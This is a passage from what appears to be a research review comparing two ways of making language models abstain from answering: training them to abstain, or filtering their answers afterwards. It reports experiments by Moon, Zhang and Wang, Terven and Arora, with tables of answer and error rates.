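One possible reason is that the models can't accurately estimate how likely they are to be right. To test this, Moon stated the probability in the prompt, alongside the model's own answer, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the twelve models averaged 0.04. Some may have relied on their own estimate instead of the stated one. When Moon asked the same question without including an answer, the average rose to 0.18.

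Moon then trained OLMo 3 7B to decide whether to answer or abstain. The training target was an answer if the model's estimated chance of being right was above a stated threshold, and an abstention otherwise. Moon trained one version with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and a later one with 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows the share of questions each version answered.

| Prompt | Trained on two thresholds | Trained on four |
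|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.3 | 17% | 64% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 31% | 27% |
| Threshold 0.75 | 1% | 5% |
| Threshold 0.75, with a request for a short reply | 93–94% | 93% |

The first version answered fewer questions at a threshold of 0.3 than at 0.5, even though answering is less risky at 0.3. The second version got the order right and did better than always abstaining at 0.4 and 0.6, two thresholds it hadn't seen. At 0.75, neither version did better than always abstaining.

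More worryingly, the last row shows that adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt brought back nearly all the answers in both versions, even though the prompt still stated the threshold. Abstention apparently depended on the form of the prompt. It held up better after TIDE's training on missing and mismatched images, where an instruction to answer directly hardly raised the mirage rate.

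Training the stated confidence worked no better on OLMo 3. In two of three runs, the model learned to report 29% confidence for about 99% of its answers. Both kinds of training worked on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where each beat always abstaining at 0.75, so the failures may be partly due to OLMo 3 or the training recipe. But Moon ran each only once on Qwen.

### Deciding after the answer

A fair test of whether abstention training has any advantage over filtering out doubtful answers afterwards must measure how well the model reads separately from how well it chooses when to abstain. Suppose a model reads 60 of 100 receipts correctly, and a filter withholds 30 of its answers, 24 of them wrong. That leaves 16 errors among 70 answers, or 23%. Now suppose a model trained to abstain withholds answers exactly as well but also corrects four of the remaining misreadings. Its error rate is 12 in 70,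 or 17%, so it appears better at choosing when to abstain, although only its reading has improved.

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated TruthRL's choice of when to abstain from the quality of its answers, using three models and three sets of factual questions. The starting model would have got 84.3% of the questions wrong on which TruthRL abstained. A filter on the starting model did equally well, at 84.6%, using semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. TruthRL's advantage over the filter came entirely from giving better answers.

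So they trained models only to answer correctly and filtered the answers afterwards. They compared the methods at the coverage TruthRL had reached:

| Method | Average share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Starting model, semantic entropy filter | 31.3% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% |
| Trained for accuracy, semantic entropy filter | 27.4% |
| Trained for accuracy, filter reading internal activations | 26.0% |

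The last method averaged 1.5 points better than three versions of TruthRL and won 17 of 27 comparisons. Nearly all the advantage came from Qwen3-8B, and TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models, so it's safer to call the two methods equally good at a given coverage. The filter's practical advantage is that a user can move its threshold. Retraining TruthRL with abstention rewards from −0.5 to +0.5 changed coverage by less than five points in eight of nine cases, far less than the 18 points Wei and colleagues found on CRAG.

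In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy training also often made filters based on the model's own confidence signals worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The filter on internal activations held up better because the researchers refitted it after training.

Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. They tried four variants of reinforcement learning with an error penalty, and the differences between them were too inconsistent across runs to show that any of the changes helped. They also trained a selector, a second copy of the model with a small set of adjusted weights, to judge whether the original model's answer was right. On TriviaQA, with thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, they set it against a filter that rescaled the original model's own confidence:

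| Method | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 |
| Filter on the original confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

The selector answered more questions and made fewer errors, so it improved the risk-coverage curve itself. Using the selector's training labels to rescale the simple filter's confidences changed nothing, because rescaling doesn't change their order. The selector runs took under two hours in total, and the reinforcement learning runs took almost 24. A longer reinforcement learning run with more than 504 training questions might have done better.

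The best counter-evidence comes from Arora and colleagues, who compared their trained decision with RLCR plus a threshold on competition mathematics. Their method got more problems right and made fewer errors at every level of caution, in both model sizes. They also trained a single model to follow five instructions, one for each level of caution. On AIME problems, moving from the least cautious instruction to the most cautious cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by only 3.1 points. The cautious instructions also improved abstention on AbstentionBench, which the training didn't cover. A trained decision can therefore respond to the prompt, at least when the prompt uses the phrases from training.

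Long reasoning may explain part of the difference from the factual questions. A model working through a problem can notice that its attempts disagree and stop, while a model asked for a birthplace has little to check. Training the model to decide when to abstain is also the natural choice for agents, because a filter applied afterward can hide a wrong answer but can't undo an action such as deleting a file.

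Filters depend on labelled examples that resemble the questions to come, a weakness that matters more for degraded inputs than for trivia. Moon's external threshold failed when moved from TriviaQA to PopQA, though in the other direction it was only too cautious. Terven and colleagues' selector also scored below zero when they moved it from TriviaQA to another set of questions, with 43% of its answers wrong, even though it ranked those answers better than the original model's confidence did.

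Developers who want a filter for blurred receipts should therefore calibrate it on blurred receipts with known totals. They may not need many. On OLMo 3, with a threshold of 0.75, Moon's filter did worse than always abstaining when calibrated on 100 labelled questions, but better when calibrated on 200.
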